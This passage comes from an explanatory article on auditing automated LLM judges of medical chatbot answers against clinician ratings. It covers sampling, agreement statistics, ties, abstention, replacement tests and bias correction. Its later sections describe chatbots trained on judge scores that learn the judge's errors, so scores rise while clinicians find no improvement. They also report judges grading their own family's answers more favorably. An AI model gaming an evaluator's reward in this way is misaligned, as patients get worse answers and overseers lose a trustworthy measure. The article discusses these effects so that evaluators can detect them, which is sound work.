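The developer then draws extra conversations on risky topics, such as chest pain, self-harm, pregnancy or a sick infant. Say 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations are risky, and the chatbot gives an unsafe answer in 5% of them and in 0.5% of the rest. That makes 50 unsafe answers in the risky conversations and 45 in the others. The random 200 would contain about two unsafe answers, while another 200 from the risky conversations would add about ten. The developer shouldn't use the judge to pick out the risky conversations, because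 it may miss the same dangers that it misses when grading.

Oversampling distorts the totals unless the developer weights each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents. About 12 of the 400 sampled answers would be unsafe, or 3%, although the true rate is just under 1%. The combined sample has about 220 risky conversations and 180 ordinary ones, so each risky one represents 4.5 conversations and each ordinary one represents 50. An unsafe answer that the judge misses in an ordinary conversation therefore counts 11 times as much as one it misses in a risky conversation.

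These weights are correct only if the developer fixes the sampling rates beforehand. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods for combining judges' scores with human ratings also require choosing cases independently of earlier results. A team that keeps adding cases wherever the judge has just failed needs a method designed for cases chosen this way.

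Clinicians should grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them or how the automated judge scored them. If clinicians compare two answers side by side, the order should be random. The automated judge should compare each pair in both orders, because order can greatly affect the result. *MeditronFO*, which describes a family of open medical models, compared its largest model with Google's MedGemma, using Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The Meditron model's win rate was 65% when its answer came first and 18% when it came second.

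Clinicians should grade answers to questions from their own specialty and be able to say when they can't judge an answer. At least two should grade each answer independently. With only one rating, nobody can tell whether a disagreement with the automated score comes from the scorer's error or the clinician's unusual opinion.

Having every clinician grade every answer is expensive. The German study *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, from July 2026, used a reasonable compromise. It tested nine LLM judges on five language models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. All ten physicians graded the answers to 200 of the questions. For each of the other 3,600, two physicians graded the answers, and the tenth physician gave an additional opinion if the first two hadn't settled every answer. The first two left 2,770 of 18,000 answers unsettled,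 and the additional opinion settled 92% of those.

Clinicians should score accuracy, omissions, safety, empathy, ethics and the course of the conversation separately, because an automated judge can be reliable on one and poor on another. They should also give an overall verdict and a short reason whenever they fail an answer. DeLucia and colleagues found that a judge and a clinician can both call an answer incomplete because of different omissions, which verdicts alone would not show.

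Finally, the developer should report both how well clinicians agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with them, and make sure the two figures are comparable. In the German study, pairs of physicians agreed at an average kappa of 0.61, while the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the consensus of all ten physicians at 0.69. This comparison favors the judge, as with the MedHELM jury. When the researchers instead compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.71, slightly above the judge's.

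### Choosing a statistic

An automated judge can look perfect on one statistic and useless on another. Suppose clinicians rate the safety of 100 answers from several chatbots from 1 to 5, where 3 is the lowest passing score. They give 60 answers a 3 and 40 answers a 2. The judge rates every answer one point higher than the clinicians do.

| Question | Statistic | Result for this judge |
|---|---|---|
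| Does it give a single answer the same rating? | Kappa | −0.32 |
| Is its rating at least close? | Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Does it rank the chatbots in the same order? | Rank correlation of their average scores | 1.0 |
| Is it lenient or strict? | Mean difference | +1.0 point |
| Does it catch the answers that clinicians fail? | Recall at the pass mark | 0 of 40 |

A developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best could use this judge. It would be dangerous as a safety filter because it passes all 40 of the answers that clinicians fail, a problem that measuring agreement within one point does not reveal.

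For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) replaces kappa. One version of the ICC excludes constant differences between raters, and this judge would score a perfect 1 on it, so researchers need to state which version they used. A rank correlation is unreliable with only three or four chatbots.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across sets of answers with different proportions of good ones. In the German study, physicians agreed with one another on 89% of the answers by Gemma 3 4B and 83% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the smaller model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66). The smaller model answered only about 14% of the questions correctly, so physicians would often have agreed by chance.

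Some studies report a variant of kappa called PABAK, which doubles the raw agreement and subtracts 1. It's less sensitive to such imbalances, which makes it a poor choice for rare harms. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe gets a PABAK of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.

Recall, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, is the most direct measure for safety. The developer should set the flagging threshold before looking at the audit data, since it could otherwise pick whichever threshold looks best on those data. It should also report the share of all answers flagged, because a judge that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

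Estimates of recall are uncertain when harms are rare. If the judge catches 8 of 10 unsafe answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. The developer in this example has only 95 unsafe answers in its records and doesn't know which ones they are, so to get 100 it would probably have to collect risky conversations over a longer period or have clinicians write additional cases.

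### Easy cases and ties

The choice of cases can change the result as much as the choice of statistic. The main judge in *MeditronFO*, Google's Gemma-4-31B, reads two answers to a difficult case written by a clinician and either picks the better one or calls them equal. The researchers had 1,325 pairs of answers that at least two clinicians had already compared. They validated the judge mainly on the 576 pairs for which all the clinicians had given the same verdict:

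| Pairs included | Judge's agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs, without ties (495) | 86.1% |
| Unanimous pairs, with ties (576) | 76.4% |
| All pairs (1,325) | 61.6% |

The first row leaves out every pair that either the clinicians or the judge called equal. The percentages imply that this removed 14 agreements and 67 disagreements, about half of all the disagreements. Ties are worth keeping because a judge that favors one of a pair that clinicians call equal will reward a chatbot for something that doesn't matter to clinicians.

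Testing only unanimous pairs is a fair way to check whether a judge gets clear cases right, and this judge still differed from the clinicians on nearly a quarter of them. But this test has no human baseline, because the clinicians agree on all of these pairs by construction. On all 1,325 pairs, the researchers compared both the judge and each clinician with the most common verdict among the other clinicians. The judge matched that verdict 61.6% of the time and a clinician 58.0%. The 61.6% is the lowest of the judge's three figures but the best evidence in its favor, because it comes with a human baseline on the same cases.

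Measured agreement also depends on how ties are recorded. The researchers usually counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Under that rule, another judge, Nemotron-3.5, agreed with the clinicians on 66% of the unanimous pairs. With the same model and answers, agreement rose to 84% when the researchers dropped ties. It fell to 21% when they instead recorded a tie unless the judge assigned one answer a substantially higher probability than a tie.

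Selection also affects the result for safety. *MeditronFO* reports a kappa of 0.311 between the judge and clinicians, which it describes as close to the 0.306 between clinicians. However, the 0.311 covers 148 pairs, apparently those on which the clinicians also agreed about safety. When the judge was compared with each clinician separately, its kappa was 0.204. This figure is fairer to compare with 0.306, and it suggests that the judge was less reliable on safety than another clinician would have been.

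### Favoritism and abstention

An audit should also check whether a judge favors its own answers or those of related models. The German study compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts on the same answers by judges from other model families. Four of the five models that both answered and judged graded their own answers more favorably than the outside judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, graded its own answers 4 points less favorably. Judges also graded other models in their own family more favorably in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

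These differences may overstate favoritism, because the calculation doesn't remove a judge's general leniency. The developer can correct for this by repeating the comparison on answers from unrelated models. If a judge rates its own answers 12 points higher than other judges do, and unrelated models' answers 9 points higher, favoritism accounts for only 3 points. Comparing the judge with clinicians instead of other judges would be better.

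Clinicians sometimes abstain from grading an answer, which judges rarely do. Physicians in the German study could abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The typical physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. If a judge never abstains, the developer can't use its abstentions to decide which answers to send to a clinician.

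Abstaining more often isn't necessarily better. The judges that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, also agreed least with physicians, and the study didn't test whether any judge abstained on the answers it would have got wrong. To find out, a developer could ask the judge for a verdict and a confidence level on every answer. Suppose the judge is wrong on 15 of 100 answers, and 10 of those errors are among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence. Sending those 20 to clinicians would leave 5 errors in the other 80, an error rate of about 6% instead of 15%. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the rate would stay at about 15%.

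The developer should always report the abstention rate alongside agreement. Studies usually leave abstentions out of the agreement figure, so a judge could raise its agreement by abstaining on all difficult cases.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a clinician

Agreement figures don't come with a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their test needs at least three people who have graded the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them, and it works like this for a panel of clinicians:

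1. Set one clinician aside.
2. For each answer, check whether the judge or that clinician is closer to the rest of the panel.
3. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the clinician, and how often the clinician is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The judge beats the clinician if its share is significantly higher than the clinician's share minus a margin, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
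5. Repeat this for every clinician, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues used a generous margin of 0.2 for experts. With that margin, a judge that is at least as close on 85% of answers can count as beating a clinician who is at least as close on 95%, if the sample is large enough.

When harms are rare, the margin can allow a useless judge to pass. Suppose three clinicians agree that 5 of 100 answers are unsafe, and the judge calls all 100 safe. The judge ties with each clinician on 95 answers and loses on 5, so its share is 95% and each clinician's is 100%. That difference is well within the margin, so the judge beats all three clinicians even though it caught none of the unsafe answers. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified test for unbalanced data like this, and a safety audit should use it.

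The test also gives different results for different qualities. In one of its ten datasets, four experts rated chatbots' emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers on ten qualities. All six models tested as judges passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other qualities. The failures were often on qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

The original test doesn't work if every conversation goes to different clinicians, as it would when the developer matches clinicians to conversations by specialty. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its program repeatedly draws three human ratings for each answer, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the clinicians' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement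 is 0.40, which may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the judge on the panel can't fall below 0.56. The judge passes only if the results show with statistical confidence that agreement stays above that limit.

This version works much better on the judge that calls everything safe. The three clinicians agree perfectly, so the margin is zero. Adding the judge to the panel lowers chance-corrected agreement from 1.0 to about 0.48, so the judge fails.

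Omar and colleagues found that about 100 answers are often enough. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of judges that were better than the human raters passed the test, and fewer than 5% of worse ones did. On 20 real datasets, few of them medical, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% with each judge's best prompt.

The test has two limits that matter for medicine. A judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Some of the safety and mental health ratings described earlier fall below that level. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority of clinicians while contradicting a minority. If psychiatrists hold two views of what a chatbot must disclose, the developer should test the judge against each group separately.

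The audit also needs three ratings per answer instead of two for at least 100 answers if the developer wants to run either test.

### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails these tests can still help estimate an average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many automated predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here, the predictions are the judge's verdicts and the measurements are the clinicians'.

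Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 10,000 answers. On the random 200, it also passes 80%, but the clinicians pass only 68%. The method subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its overall pass rate:

corrected pass rate = 0.80 − (0.80 − 0.68) = 0.68

Here the corrected rate equals the clinicians' own pass rate, because the judge passed the same share of the sample as of the whole set. If the judge had passed 84% of the sample, this would suggest the sample happened to contain better answers than the whole set, and the corrected rate would be 0.80 − (0.84 − 0.68), or 0.64.

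The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the clinicians disagree:

standard error = √[(d − b²) / n + p(1 − p) / N]

Here d is the share of sampled answers on which they disagree, b is the difference between their pass rates (0.12), n is the 200 sampled answers, p is the judge's pass rate and N is the 10,000 answers. (The formula treats the 200 as separate from the 10,000, which makes almost no difference at this size.)

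Suppose the judge and the clinicians disagree on 16% of the 200 sampled answers, with the judge passing 28 that the clinicians fail and failing 4 that they pass. The judge's pass rate on the sample is then 12 points too high, so its overall rate of 80% is corrected to 68%. The standard error is √[(0.16 − 0.0144) / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000], or 0.027, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 73%. The judge's verdicts alone would have given 80% plus or minus 0.8 points, a much narrower interval centered 12 points too high.

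The clinicians' 200 verdicts alone would give 68% plus or minus 6.5 points, so adding the judge narrows the interval only a little. Without the judge, the developer would need clinicians' verdicts on about 290 answers to get the same precision.

A noisier judge can make the estimate worse. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the basic method with a tuned version, which starts from the clinicians' pass rate and gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In this example, their formulas give the following margins of error:

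| Judge and clinicians disagree on | Clinicians alone | Basic correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of answers | ±6.5 points | ±4.6 | ±4.5 |
| 16% | ±6.5 | ±5.3 | ±5.1 |
| 30% | ±6.5 | ±7.4 | ±6.3 |

With 30% disagreement between the automated judge and clinicians, the basic correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. The tuned version avoids this problem, but the judge then barely improves the estimate.

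*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a different correction, based on the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad ones it fails). With 16% disagreement, these are 97% and 56%. The correction also gives 68%, but with a margin of ±8.3 points. Chen and colleagues proved that with large samples this correction is always less precise than the basic prediction-powered method. But a developer can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to other chatbots without paying for more clinician ratings.

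All these methods correct the average toward the clinicians' verdicts, so they also reproduce any bias that the clinicians share. They don't correct individual scores. The developer learns that the judge's scores are 12 points too high overall, but not which of the other 9,800 answers the judge wrongly passed. If the developer used those scores as a training reward, the chatbot would still learn from the errors.

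### Repeating the audit after training

A judge's error rates can change with the answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened this incorrect gap to 33 points.

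The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 means no better than chance. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. No correction was reliable with a J as low as Gemma's. Combining the tuned correction with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

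Fiedler compared two different models, not one model before and after training. Training could cause a larger change, because it rewards answers that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 90% after training. Subtracting the old 12-point error gives 78%, an apparent 10-point gain over the original 68%. Correcting for the judge's old sensitivity and specificity gives 87%. But if clinicians pass only 66% of a new random sample, they have detected no improvement, and the judge's error has doubled from 12 points to 24.

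A validation study may also provide little evidence of how accurately the judge scores the model that the developer wants to test. Only 3 of the 1,325 pairs used to check the judge in *MeditronFO* contained an answer from one of the new models, and the researchers acknowledge that they validated the judge on other models' answers. The new models usually write longer answers than the models they were built from. All six scored higher on HealthBench, but after an adjustment for length, the largest model's gain fell from 10.0 points to 4.6, and two other models showed a loss.

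The second audit should therefore use new conversations, new clinician ratings, and criteria that were not used in training, like the physicians' consensus criteria that revealed the decline reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

The simplest such criterion is a blind comparison of whole replies. Clinicians see the old and new chatbots' replies to the same message, in random order and without the training rubric, and choose the one they would rather a patient received. The comparison should include both the risky messages and the random ones. If two clinicians review each of 200 messages, they make 400 comparisons in total. If the judge's score has risen but clinicians prefer the old replies, the developer should keep the old chatbot.
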